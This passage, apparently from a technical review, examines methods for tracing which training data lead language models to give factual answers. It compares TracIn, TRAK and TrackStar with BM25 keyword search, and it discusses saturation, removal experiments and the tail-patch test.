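Akyürek and colleagues carefully tuned TracIn by rescaling the gradients as the optimiser had during training, choosing the layers that gave the best results, and scaling every gradient to length one. This last change, unit normalisation, makes the score depend only on how closely two gradients point in the same direction. In the earlier three-city example, it changes the scores of the Paris, Lyon and Rome texts from +0.26, −0.44 and −0.24 to +1, −0.93 and −0.42. Before normalisation, the Lyon text had the largest score in magnitude only because its gradient was longer than that of the Paris text.

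They also tested an embedding method, which compares the numbers that the network computes internally while processing each text. As a check, they included a crude method that gives an equal score to every example with the same answer as the query. The table shows each method's MRR, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Real facts, checkpoints from pretraining | Real facts, checkpoints from fine-tuning | Invented facts |
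|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (uses no checkpoints) | 77.6 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| TracIn | 62.4 | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| Embeddings | 60.6 | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 67.7 | 58.5 | 100.0 |
| Same answer only | 14.5 | 14.5 | 36.5 |

On real facts, BM25 did best, with its default settings and no information about the model. The other results are upper bounds, so the true difference in MRR may be even larger. Recall@10 was much closer, at 60.9% for BM25, 57.5% for the better version of TracIn and 61.7% for the best combination. BM25's advantage was therefore mainly in ranking a correct sentence first more often.

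TracIn's results also depended heavily on implementation details. With checkpoints from pretraining, leaving out unit normalisation lowered MRR by 33 points. Counting the marker that ends each answer as part of the answer lowered it by 25 points, although doing so seemed to help slightly with checkpoints from fine-tuning.

Some sentences that TracIn retrieved shared little with the query except a name. For "Mishal Husain works for ___", it first returned a correct sentence about a BBC programme that Husain had joined. The next two were about the physicist Tasneem Zehra Husain and a man called Husain who was born in Malaysia. This may be because the best-performing layer was the word embedding layer.

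*DATE-LM* (2025) repeated the comparison on a pool of 6,708 training examples with Pythia-1b, a newer model that continues text from left to right. BM25 again did better, with an MRR of 0.68, compared with 0.35 for the best of the six model-based methods.

### Saturation

Akyürek and colleagues identified saturation as an important reason for these results. The pretraining data of mT5 included all of Wikipedia, so the model had already been trained on text about the facts in FTRACE-TREX. For any fact it had already learned, the query's gradients would be close to zero at every fine-tuning checkpoint.

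A small query gradient does not change the ranking by itself, because at any one checkpoint it shrinks all the scores in the same proportion. But a training sentence also has a small gradient if the model can already fill its gap, so it can rank below unrelated sentences that the model predicts badly. Unit normalisation corrects for the difference in gradient length, but it can't help if the remaining gradient mostly reflects something other than the fact, such as the exact wording.

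Saturation also makes the labels less trustworthy. If the model learned a fact in pretraining, the fine-tuning sentences did not teach it, and a good method should not rank them highly. Restricting the test to queries that the model first got wrong reduces this problem but does not remove it. The right answer might have been the model's fourth guess, only slightly less likely than the first three. Training on almost any related sentence could then raise its probability enough to make it the top guess.

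The invented facts avoid both problems, and TracIn and embeddings did better than BM25 on them. TracIn's top ten results were 99.5% correct, compared with 52% for BM25. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that methods that use the model may have advantages over keyword search when saturation and word overlap are controlled for.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to saturation. FTRACE-SYNTH also has much simpler sentences and fewer shared words. The embedding method scored 35 points higher than its best result on real facts, even though it uses no gradients and so cannot be affected by near-zero ones. Even the crude method based on the answer alone more than doubled its score, so the invented facts were probably easier in general. BM25 also improved, despite the efforts to reduce word overlap. One likely reason is that MRR counts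 only the first correct text, and some of the 62 labelled proponents for each fact happen to use the same spelling as the query. TracIn's perfect score is an upper bound, so it does not prove that TracIn would beat BM25 on all 3.19 million invented training examples.

Comparing checkpoints tests the saturation explanation more directly, and the results are mixed. For facts learned during fine-tuning, TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining (62.4) than with those from fine-tuning (48.6). Saturation could explain this, because the model had not yet learned the answers during pretraining, so its gradients should have been larger.

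Akyürek and colleagues also tested facts that the model had learned during pretraining. The fine-tuning checkpoints did better on these facts, scoring 64.2 against 54.5. Saturation should have produced the opposite result, because the model already knew these facts when fine-tuning began. The researchers warn against comparing the two groups of facts, since those learned in pretraining have about 2.5 times as many labelled proponents, but this doesn't explain a difference between checkpoints tested on the same facts. Saturation follows from the gradient formula, but something else must also have affected TracIn's results.

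### How TRAK computes its scores

In *TRAK* (2023), Park, Georgiev and colleagues tested a new method of the same name on FTRACE-TREX. They argued that a method is useful if it can predict how the model would behave after training on different data. To measure this, they chose 100 random halves of a training set and trained five models on each. They then added up a method's scores for the examples in each half and checked whether these sums ranked the halves in the same order as the models' actual outputs on a query. In tests on images and short texts, TRAK predicted the outputs about as well as methods that had to train over 100 times as many models.

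TRAK is close to the influence functions of Koh and Liang, with changes that make it practical for large networks. It measures the model's output by its log-odds:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the correct answer. As p approaches 1, the loss becomes flat but the log-odds keeps rising, so its gradient does not fade merely because the model is confident. If an answer has several tokens, TRAK adds up their log-odds.

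The method treats the network as if its log-odds changed in a straight line as the parameters move away from their trained values. This turns the network into a simple statistical model, logistic regression, for which there is a standard formula for the effect of removing an example. To save space, TRAK multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers. This shortens it from millions of entries to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. For one trained model, the score is

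score = query gradient · K⁻¹ · training gradient × (1 − p of the training example)

K is a table computed from the gradients of all the training examples, and it replaces the Hessian. With a single parameter, K would be the sum of the squared slopes of all the training examples. Dividing by K gives less weight to directions in which many examples have large gradients, so features common to the whole training set do not dominate the scores. Removing K lowered the correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.50 to 0.06 in one image experiment. The last factor, 1 − p, reduces the scores of training examples that the model already predicts well.

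TRAK averages these quantities over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce the effect of chance. It then sets small scores to zero.

Park and colleagues used mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, and candidate sets with 300 distractors. The MRR was 0.42 for TRAK, 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. Akyürek and colleagues had found 0.49 to 0.62 for TracIn, and Park and colleagues attributed their lower figure to the different model. TRAK's result also depended on the small candidate sets, since its MRR fell from 0.401 to 0.001 when Chang and colleagues used it to rank 19.6 million sentences.

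### Removing the proponents

TRAK was much worse than keyword search by this measure. Park and colleagues suspected that the labels caused this result, and tested this by removing training examples and fine-tuning again.

They selected 50 queries that mT5-small had answered wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards. They then made three reduced versions of the training data. The first left out the 500 examples with the highest TRAK scores for each query, the second left out the top 500 from BM25 for each query, and the third left out every labelled proponent of the 50 facts. They fine-tuned the pretrained model separately on each version and averaged the accuracy on the 50 queries over eight models.

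| Examples removed | Number | Share of the training data | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 17,914 | 1.1% | 34% |
| Highest BM25 scores | 18,146 | 1.2% | 10% |
| Labelled proponents | 10,780 | 0.7% | 12% |

Without any of the labelled proponents, the models still answered about 44 of the 50 queries correctly (third row). This was surprising because those sentences were supposed to have taught the model these facts. Removing the examples chosen by BM25, the best method at finding labelled proponents, made just as little difference. Removing TRAK's choices had about three times as much effect, although TRAK was much worse at finding labelled proponents.

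The falls are measured from a starting accuracy of 100% because the researchers selected only facts that one fine-tuned model had answered correctly. Another model trained on the same data might have missed some of them by chance, so a fall of 10% or 12% could be partly or even entirely due to retraining. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with TRAK scores from a single model. Retraining on the full data gave an accuracy of only 86%, and removing the examples selected using TRAK lowered it by just 8 more points.

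The chance effect makes the labelled proponents look even less important. It does not explain why TRAK's choices mattered more than BM25's in the original experiment, since both sets were about the same size and both results included the effect of retraining. Park and colleagues reported accuracy only on the 50 queries, so it is unclear whether the removed examples were important for those particular facts or helped the model with a whole type of question.

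TRAK also succeeded only partly. Models trained without the examples it selected still answered 33 of the 50 queries on average. If those answers depended on particular training examples, TRAK did not find enough of them.

### Why did the labelled sentences matter so little?

Park and colleagues suggested three explanations, several of which Akyürek and colleagues had already raised as possible weaknesses of the dataset. One is that the labels contain errors. The labels come from TREx, which was labelled partly automatically, and some are doubtful. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", with the answer "piano", one labelled proponent says only that Leighton wrote a prize-winning piece for piano. *FASTTRACK* describes another apparent error. The query says that "President of the Executive Yuan" is a legal term in Taiwan, and a labelled proponent lists the offices of the politician Hsieh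 Tung-min without mentioning the Executive Yuan.

But wrong labels of this kind are not enough to explain the result. The models must have learned the answers from something, so many unlabelled sentences would also have to state the facts. BM25 should have found a good number of these, because sentences that state the same fact usually share names with the query. It chose 500 sentences per query, more than twice the average of about 216 labelled proponents for these facts, yet removing them lowered accuracy by only 10%. Unlabelled sentences could explain this only if they used very different words from the query. Park and colleagues also thought errors were unlikely to be the whole explanation.

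The second possibility is that the models combined facts, as in the example of the pyramid in Giza and Giza in Egypt. Such sentences would have no label, and BM25 might miss them because each contains only part of the query. This could well explain some of the 44 correct answers, but the experiment provides no direct evidence for it, because nobody checked whether TRAK's choices contained such pairs. An experiment on FTRACE-SYNTH would rule out this explanation. Its facts are random, so a model could not infer one from the others and could only guess if every statement of it were removed.

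The third explanation is that the models learned from the form of sentences, as when a model learns from a sentence about Bulgarians what to call a person from Korea. This is plausible because the dataset's 31,479 queries have only 41 relations and 2,266 different answers, so each answer is correct for about 14 queries on average. A model can answer some queries correctly by learning which answers are common for a relation and which kinds of names go with them. If it has learned that people with French names often speak French, it can answer many queries about native languages without having read about the people in them.

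Gradient methods also tend to favour such examples. *FASTTRACK* gives TracIn's results for the query "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___". The top result was about the election of a comptroller in Maryland. The second was a sentence about something found in Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Maryland and several other states, with "Maryland" blanked out. This sentence is useless as evidence, but training on it may well make "Maryland" more likely as the missing word in other sentences.

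A fourth explanation is saturation. mT5 may have learned many of the facts from Wikipedia during pretraining without being able to produce them in response to these queries. Fine-tuning on more than a million examples with gaps would then teach it how to answer such queries, largely regardless of whether those examples included the fact itself. This would explain why removing the labelled proponents had little effect. It also fits the larger effect of removing the examples TRAK selected, if those were the ones that taught the model how to answer a particular type of query.

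The last two explanations seem most likely to account for most of the result. They are hard to tell apart because in both cases the important fine-tuning examples resemble the query in form and don't have to state the fact.

### Should a proponent state the fact?

After the removal experiment, Park and colleagues used "fact tracing" to mean finding texts that support an answer, and "behaviour tracing" to mean finding the training data that caused it. This changed the meaning of "fact tracing", because Akyürek and colleagues had also wanted to find the examples that caused a particular model to make a prediction. They had used sentences stating the fact as the best available labels. The two groups shared that goal but disagreed about whether those labels were a good way to measure success.

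*FASTTRACK*, published the following year, argues that a proponent must state or imply the fact, because the purpose of fact tracing is to find the source of a model's knowledge, partly to help deal with false answers, and a related sentence is not enough for that. Its method groups the training texts by topic, then uses another language model to judge whether each text in the relevant groups supports the query. In a test with 100 queries from FTRACE-TREX and a pool of 10,000 examples, this method had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. F1 combines precision, the share of retrieved texts that are correct, with recall, the share of correct texts that are retrieved, and has a maximum of 1.

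The strongest argument for this view is that people can check the results. Anyone can read a sentence and decide whether it says where David was born, and the answer doesn't depend on the random seed of a training run. If a method instead returns a list of southern American states, a reader can't tell whether the list shows something surprising about the model or the method has failed. Someone could excuse almost any bad result by saying that the model learned the fact indirectly. The invented facts also give this view some support. The sentences that state an invented fact are its only possible source, so a method meant to find causes has to rank them highly.

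The argument for the other view is that supporting sentences exist regardless of what the model has learned, so finding them cannot explain its answer. Even the method in *FASTTRACK* never uses the model whose answer it traces. Explaining why a particular model says "Paris" requires evidence from the model or its training.

This matters when someone wants to change a model's answers. Suppose a model wrongly answers that David was born in Lyon, and its developer deletes every training sentence with this claim. The removal experiment suggests that a retrained model could still give the same answer, because it has learned that "Lyon" is a likely ending for sentences about French painters. The developer would need to know which examples made "Lyon" likely. Many of them might be true sentences about people born in Lyon, so deleting them would correct one answer but make others wrong.

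## 2024: ranking a whole pretraining corpus for each query

The first tests on facts used fine-tuning data and mostly ranked a few hundred candidate texts per query. But much of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and a short list of candidates can miss influential passages. In October 2024, Chang and colleagues published TrackStar, which ranks all 365 million passages of C4 for every query. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on those passages.

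In such a model, the gradient of one passage is a list of 8 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 32 gigabytes, and the gradients of all the passages would take up about 12 million terabytes. Researchers can avoid storing gradients by computing each one, comparing it with the query's gradient and discarding it. But every new set of queries then requires another pass through the corpus, which takes about as much computation as one round of training. Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had therefore searched only a small part of the pretraining data, for fewer than 100 predictions.

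TrackStar instead shrinks each gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores the result, so the computationally heavy pass through the corpus happens only once. For each new query, it only has to compute the query's gradient and compare it with the stored ones.

### How TrackStar computes a score

For any text, whether a passage or a query, the shortened gradient is

G = R^(−1/2) · P · (gradient / √V)

and the score of a passage for a query is

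score = (G of passage / its length) · (G of query / its length)

Chang and colleagues start by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to all the parameters except those of the word embedding layer. Akyürek and colleagues had gotten their best results with that layer.

The next step divides each parameter's slope by √V, where V is an estimate of that parameter's average squared slope that the optimiser keeps during training. This puts the slopes on the same scale. Without it, a parameter whose slope is typically around 100 would dominate one whose slope is around 0.1 in every dot product, whatever the texts were about. Adafactor, the optimiser used here, rescales the slopes in the same way at every training step, so the result also reflects more closely how training on the passage would change the parameters.

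P stands for a random projection, which turns the 8 billion slopes into 65,536 numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of the slopes. As in TRAK, this roughly preserves the dot product of two gradients. Terms that pair a slope with its counterpart in the other gradient add up, while terms that pair different slopes have random signs and mostly cancel. For an ideal projection of this size, the typical error in the dot product is about 1/256 of the product of the two gradients' lengths.

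A single table of random weights for all 8 billion slopes would be far too big. Since the model's parameters and their gradients form rectangular tables, Chang and colleagues multiply each gradient table by a narrow random table on each side to get a small table of 64 by 64 numbers. Pruthi and colleagues had described this method in 2020. For a table of 4,096 by 16,384 parameters, it takes about 1.3 million random weights instead of 275 billion. Chang and colleagues combine the tables of four neighbouring layers before projecting them, and treat the two main parts of each layer separately, so the 32 layers produce 16 small tables with 65,536 numbers in total.

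R is an autocorrelation matrix, a table of how large each of the 65,536 numbers tends to be across many texts and which of them tend to be large together. Like the table K in TRAK, it is used to give less weight to directions in which many gradients are large. Chang and colleagues calculate it separately for each of the 16 blocks to save computation. Applying R^(−1/2) to both the passage and the query has the same effect as putting the inverse of R between them, where an influence function puts the inverse of the Hessian.

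This correction was not enough at first, because many of the top passages imitated the form of the query and had little to do with the fact. Every query about a birthplace uses the same template, "[name] was born in the city of:", so all these queries share a large part of their gradients. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed two tables, one computed from the queries and one from the passages:

R = λ × R of the queries + (1 − λ) × R of the passages

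For example, suppose the template's direction has an average squared size of 100 in the queries and 1 in the passages, and the direction for one particular fact has an average squared size of 1 in both. If R came from the passages alone, both directions would count equally. With λ = 0.9, the template's value in R is 90.1 and the fact's is still 1, so the template's direction counts about 1/90 as much as the fact's.

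Using only the queries' table would give too much weight to directions that hardly occur in the queries. A direction with a size of 0.001 there would count 1,000 times as much as the fact. If its size in the passages is 1, the mixture limits this to about ten times. Chang and colleagues chose λ so that the mixture reduced the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest directions in the queries. This made λ 0.90 for single sentences and 0.99 for C4, whose longer passages have larger gradients.

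Later work supports the idea that form strongly affects gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) rewrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data. After correcting for noise, the cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for different question sets in the same answer format and about zero for the same questions in different kinds of format. These were fine-tuning examples, so the effect may not be equally strong for web pages, but the result shows why a method for finding facts needs to suppress the template.

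The last step scales both shortened gradients to length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. TrackStar computes this cosine for every passage and returns the top k, usually ten. Chang and colleagues call these passages the proponents of the query. Pruthi and colleagues used the word for any training example with a positive score. Very many of the 365 million passages probably have slightly positive scores, so in retrieval work a proponent is a passage at the top of the ranking.

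### Why normalisation matters

A long passage has many tokens, and their gradients add up. Suppose the model has only two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 0). A long irrelevant page has the gradient (3, 10), and a short relevant text has (0.9, 0.2).

| Text | Gradient | Length of gradient | Dot product with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long irrelevant page | (3, 10) | 10.44 | 3 | 0.29 |
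| Short relevant text | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

The dot product ranks the long page first, although most of the page's gradient is unrelated to the query. The cosine ranks the short text first because its gradient points in almost the same direction as the query's.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, had described this problem for influence functions, which tended to return the same few outliers for many different queries. They proposed a measure called relative influence. Instead of looking for the example with the largest effect on the query, it looks for the one with the largest effect for a given amount of change to the model as a whole. In one version, the formula is

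relative influence = influence on the query / √(self-influence)

In TrackStar, self-influence corresponds to the squared length of G for a passage, so dividing by the length gives this version of relative influence.

Barshan and colleagues retrieved the top five training images for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10. Ordinary influence functions returned only 4,869 different images, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. Relative influence returned about 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. Its results were therefore much more specific to the queries and contained more typical images.

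However, a low cosine does not show that a passage had little effect on the answer. If a training step is proportional to the gradient, a step on the long page in the table would reduce the query's loss about three times as much as a step on the short text. The cosine leaves out this difference because the long page would also change many of the model's other predictions. That makes relative influence a sensible measure for someone looking for a specific explanation.

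Normalisation can also favour texts that are too short. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia and ranked sentences with a method that also uses cosines. About 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most named one of the right entities. The researchers attribute this to normalisation, because a single mention of a name makes up a large part of such a short text's gradient.

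### The models, the facts and the measures

Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through English C4, each about 160 billion tokens. For the largest model, the stored gradients of all the passages took up 87 terabytes.

The queries came from TREx, the collection of facts from Wikipedia that Akyürek and colleagues also used. Chang and colleagues wrote a template for each of 97 relations, such as birthplace or native language, and selected 5,415 facts. They balanced facts that are rare in C4 with facts that are common in it, and limited how often answers like "USA" could appear. Each query ended with the correct answer, even if the model would have given a different one.

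The researchers searched two collections. The first was 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia article summaries, with an average of 2.5 sentences labelled as stating each fact. The models had not trained on this collection, although C4 may contain some of the same text. The second was C4, which contains everything the models had trained on. C4 has no labels, so another language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated or implied the fact. When the researchers checked 200 of its judgements by hand, it was wrong about 13% of the passages it had accepted and 11% of those it had rejected.

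MRR and recall@10 measure how well a method finds texts that state the fact. To measure influence, Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch test. It trains the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, with the same settings as in pretraining, and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer in percentage points. The test restores the original model before the next passage, so the steps do not build on each other. The final score averages the changes over the top ten passages for each query and then over all the queries.

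### Which corrections helped

Chang and colleagues tested the method on the Wikipedia sentences, adding its parts one by one. Several of the combinations are close to earlier methods. The table also includes Gecko, a text embedding model that compares texts by meaning and, like BM25, does not use the model under study.

| Method | Tail-patch gain (percentage points) | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
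| Labelled sentences | 0.52 | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.41 | 0.592 | 0.773 |
| Gecko | 0.31 | 0.620 | 0.794 |
| Dot product of projected gradients | 0.35 | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| With unit normalisation | 0.65 | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| With normalisation and R from passages | 0.85 | 0.290 | 0.399 |
| With normalisation and √V | 0.71 | 0.300 | 0.413 |
| With all three | 0.87 | 0.295 | 0.406 |
| TrackStar (all three, with mixed R) | 0.90 | 0.365 | 0.496 |

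Normalisation made by far the biggest difference, quadrupling the MRR and nearly doubling the tail-patch gain. R and √V improved the results further, but using both was hardly better than using one. This makes sense because both approximate the Hessian and correct for some of the same things.

Adding the queries' table to R raised the MRR from 0.295 to 0.365 but the tail-patch gain only from 0.87 to 0.90. Suppressing the template therefore helped TrackStar find sentences that state the fact, but these sentences were barely more influential than the ones they replaced.

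Chang and colleagues traced TRAK's failure on this collection to its lack of normalisation and to the factor 1 − p, which TRAK applies once to a whole text. Applying the factor to each token separately raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122. Taking the gradient of the loss instead of TRAK's log-odds made much less difference.

Larger projections also give better results. For the two smaller models, the results had nearly stopped improving at 65,536 numbers per passage. They were still improving for the largest model, but the researchers had no room for a larger index. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off between storage and accuracy on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). They compared the scores with the results of retraining on 100 random halves of the data, as Park and colleagues had done for TRAK. TrackStar's correlation with the retrained models rose from 0.13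 to 0.26 when its stored gradients grew from 36 to 575 gigabytes.

Li and colleagues then stored each shortened gradient table as the product of two much thinner tables, which gave a correlation of 0.14 with only 4 gigabytes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Kim, 2026) instead kept only one bit for each stored number, which leaves room for more numbers. On GPT-2, this method predicted the effects of retraining better than the other compression methods compared, and used a sixteenth of their storage. So some of TrackStar's errors probably come from compression, and newer methods can reduce them without a larger index.

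### Stating the fact and moving the model

The search through all of C4 gave similar results, with larger differences.

| Method | Tail-patch gain (percentage points) | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.83 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | 0.54 | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| Gradient dot product, with √V | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Gradient cosine, with √V | 1.95 | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| TrackStar | 2.11 | 0.338 | 0.515 |

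For about half of the facts, TrackStar ranked a passage that states the fact in the top ten out of 365 million. BM25, which doesn't use the model, did so for 85% of the facts. Yet one training step on a passage from TrackStar raised the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much as a step on a passage from BM25. Without normalisation, the gradient method was useless because it often returned long, irrelevant passages. C4 passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long, so their gradients vary in magnitude much more than those of single sentences.

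The comparison with the labelled Wikipedia sentences is even more striking, because nearly all of them state the fact, whereas BM25 can make mistakes. A training step on a labelled sentence raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a sentence TrackStar chose. These averages used two or three labelled sentences per fact and ten from TrackStar, but the difference was just as clear when Chang and colleagues used one of each, with gains of 0.89 points for the labelled sentences and 1.90 for TrackStar's. TrackStar also had at least twice the tail-patch gain of BM25 with two other sets of templates.

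These results agree with the removal experiment of Park and colleagues, in which deleting the labelled sentences had little effect on the answers. They extend the evidence to thousands of facts, a larger model and a full pretraining corpus. But the tail-patch test measures the effect of training a finished model on one more text, while Park and colleagues measured the effect of leaving certain texts out of training altogether.

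### How independent is the tail-patch test?

Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch test because they could not afford to pretrain the model again without the retrieved passages. The test has a weakness, however. It measures almost the same thing that a gradient score estimates. When Adafactor takes a small step on a passage, the first-order approximation behind TracIn gives

reduction in query loss ≈ learning rate × query gradient · (passage gradient / √V)

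and the probability of the answer rises by about its current value times this reduction. If the answer has a probability of 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.02, the probability rises by about 0.01, or one percentage point.

TrackStar therefore chooses passages using gradients from the same checkpoint as the test, and these gradients largely determine the test's result. BM25 chooses passages by their words, and the labelled sentences are included because they state a fact, so neither set is chosen for a large effect on the model. A gradient method that searches millions of texts for the largest effect should beat both on this test, unless its approximations are very poor.

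The test still checks those approximations, and some methods fail it. By the formula above, the plain dot product should do better than TrackStar, because it is closer to the predicted change and ignores side effects on other texts. On C4, the dot product gained only 0.04 points, compared with 2.11 for TrackStar. Chang and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that normalisation and R mainly remove noise.

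Random projection may be one source of that noise, since its errors grow with the length of the gradients. If one passage's gradient is 50 times as long as another's, the typical error in its dot product is also 50 times as large. Among 365 million passages, some with long gradients will then reach the top by chance. Step size may matter too, because Adafactor normally limits how far one step can move the parameters. A very large gradient then does not lead to an equally large step, so the cosine is a better guide to the step's effect than the dot product.

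The evidence on whether tail-patch results agree with retraining so far comes from small models. Li and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 small, using a version of the test that takes one step on all the top examples together. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* had used the same version in 2025, with 128 examples in a step. Among the gradient methods, those with better tail-patch results also predicted the outcome of retraining better. The method that fit this pattern least was the only one that doesn't use gradients. It compares the model's internal representations of texts, and Li and colleagues suspect that it does not pick the examples that cause the largest parameter updates.

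This supports using the tail-patch test to compare TrackStar with other gradient methods. It gives much less support for using the test to compare TrackStar with BM25, which does not use gradients. A passage chosen by BM25 might have taught the model a fact early in training but have little effect on the finished model.

A different version of the test gave the opposite result. Berdoz and colleagues trained a small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and traced 25 sentences it had generated. One training step on the top ten texts from BM25 changed the probability of a sentence by 57% of its original value, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random texts.

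This shows that TrackStar's advantage depends on the model, the type of query and the details of the test. It does not refute the results on C4, because the tests differed. Berdoz and colleagues counted decreases in probability as well as increases, traced whole sentences instead of short answers, and ran TrackStar without the queries' part of R. Whole sentences also give BM25 many more words to match.

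### What a final model can reveal

TrackStar and the tail-patch test both compute all their gradients at the last checkpoint. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that scores of this kind measure how sensitive the final model is to a training example, not how much the example contributed to the model. A researcher who can repeat the training can measure that contribution by leaving the example out, and one who has the checkpoints can follow the example's effects during training, but one who has only the final model can do neither.

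TrackStar would give a text that was never in the training data exactly the same score as an identical passage from C4, even though only the C4 passage contributed to the model. This is because the score depends only on the text, the query, the final model and the fixed corrections. The search through the Wikipedia sentences has this problem, since it ranks sentences by the effect they would have on the model, whether or not the model was trained on them.

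Conversely, a passage can contribute a lot to a prediction even though the final model is no longer sensitive to it. Suppose a passage taught the model early in training that Jacques-Louis David was born in Paris, and hundreds of later passages repeated the fact. By the end of training, the model predicts "Paris" with confidence, and little of the early passage's gradient still concerns David's birthplace. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* makes the same point about choosing data for future training, where the passages that helped most in the past may not be the most useful now.

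Wei and colleagues propose a standard for measuring a model's sensitivity to a training example. They continue training the final model with and without the example, compare the results, and average over many random orders of the data. They show mathematically that gradient scores and influence functions approximate this procedure, and they tested the approximation on tabular data, images and short texts. Dot products and cosines of gradients often matched the procedure's results well at first, but the match faded as training continued. The match for influence functions faded less, but it was never as close as the simpler scores' best match. All the matches were much weaker on images and text.

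The dot product also generally did better than the cosine, and Wei and colleagues note that their theory gives no reason to normalise. Their experiments used tables and images rather than the long web pages that cause the worst errors in C4, so the results don't show that TrackStar should drop normalisation. They do confirm that normalisation is a practical remedy for noise and outliers, and that a cosine does not estimate how much a passage changed the answer.

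Following the whole training run can give much better results. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different parts of the data. They measured how closely four methods' predictions correlated with the actual results. The correlation was 0.18 for TrackStar and 0.26 for EK-FAC, an influence function with a more detailed approximation of the Hessian. Both use only the final model. The correlation was 0.39 for SOURCE, which uses several checkpoints, and 0.98 for MAGIC, which works backwards through every training step.

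The missing history explains only part of the gap, because TrackStar also compressed the gradients heavily, while EK-FAC did not compress them at all. MAGIC is impractical for a long pretraining run. Using a few checkpoints would be more realistic, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that they estimate an example's contribution better late in training, when the parameters change less between checkpoints. Chang and colleagues had trained their own models, so they could have used earlier checkpoints of the largest one to search C4. Each checkpoint would have required another pass through the corpus and, without stronger compression, another 87 terabytes of storage.

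To test the scores, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all of Wikipedia and another without the sentences that mention both parts of certain facts, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed many sentences that mention only one part, if that part was rare. The first model got 261 facts right that the second got wrong, probably because of the removed sentences in most cases. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because each model was trained only once.

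The researchers then checked whether the removed sentences that mention both parts of a fact ranked highly for that fact. They ranked each sentence by how much more it supported the correct answer than a wrong one. TrackStar did best of the three gradient methods on facts, but at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts.

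## What the proponents of factual answers contain

For about half of the facts that Chang and colleagues tested, none of TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages from C4 stated the fact. To see what the passages did contain, they sorted the top ten proponents of every query into four groups. A language model picked out the passages that state or imply the fact. A program then sorted the rest, by matching words, into those that mention both the subject and the answer, only one of them, or neither. The program also noted partial matches, such as a passage that contains only a person's surname.

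The researchers estimated how common each fact is by counting the C4 passages that mention both its subject and its answer. For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, close to 40% of the proponents stated or implied the fact. Another 40% matched at least one word of the subject or the answer, and about 20% matched none. The judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out here, and correcting for them would put the share of proponents that stated or implied the fact at about 41%.

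Across all the facts, 62% of the proponents contained at least part of the answer. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many randomly chosen passages would also match. C4 passages can be long, and many of the answers are common names like "United States", where a single word is enough for a partial match.

The table shows six of the retrieved passages. Each was the top result for its query, except the one for "Présent", which came third.

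| Query | Answer | Retrieved passage | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happily Divorced had cast members named | Fran Drescher | News that the star of *Happily Divorced*, Fran Drescher, has married | States the fact |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema had the following native language | Dutch | A family history that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam | Makes the answer likely |
| Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of | Addis Ababa | A biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor who writes about Ethiopia | Same first name |
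| Disneyland is named after | Walt Disney | A page about Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw | Same relation |
| Présent is in the following language | English (the model's mistake) | A notice, repeated many times, that an entry is only available in English and certain other languages | Repeats the answer |
| Cadillac was formed in the city of | Detroit | An announcement of a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia | None |

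### Clues, names and repeated words

The passage about van Scheltema does not mention his native language, but a man born in Amsterdam to a family from the Netherlands probably spoke Dutch. A model that has learned elsewhere which language people speak in Amsterdam can infer this. The passage never uses the word "Dutch", so it presumably affects the answer through related words like "Amsterdam" and "Netherlands".

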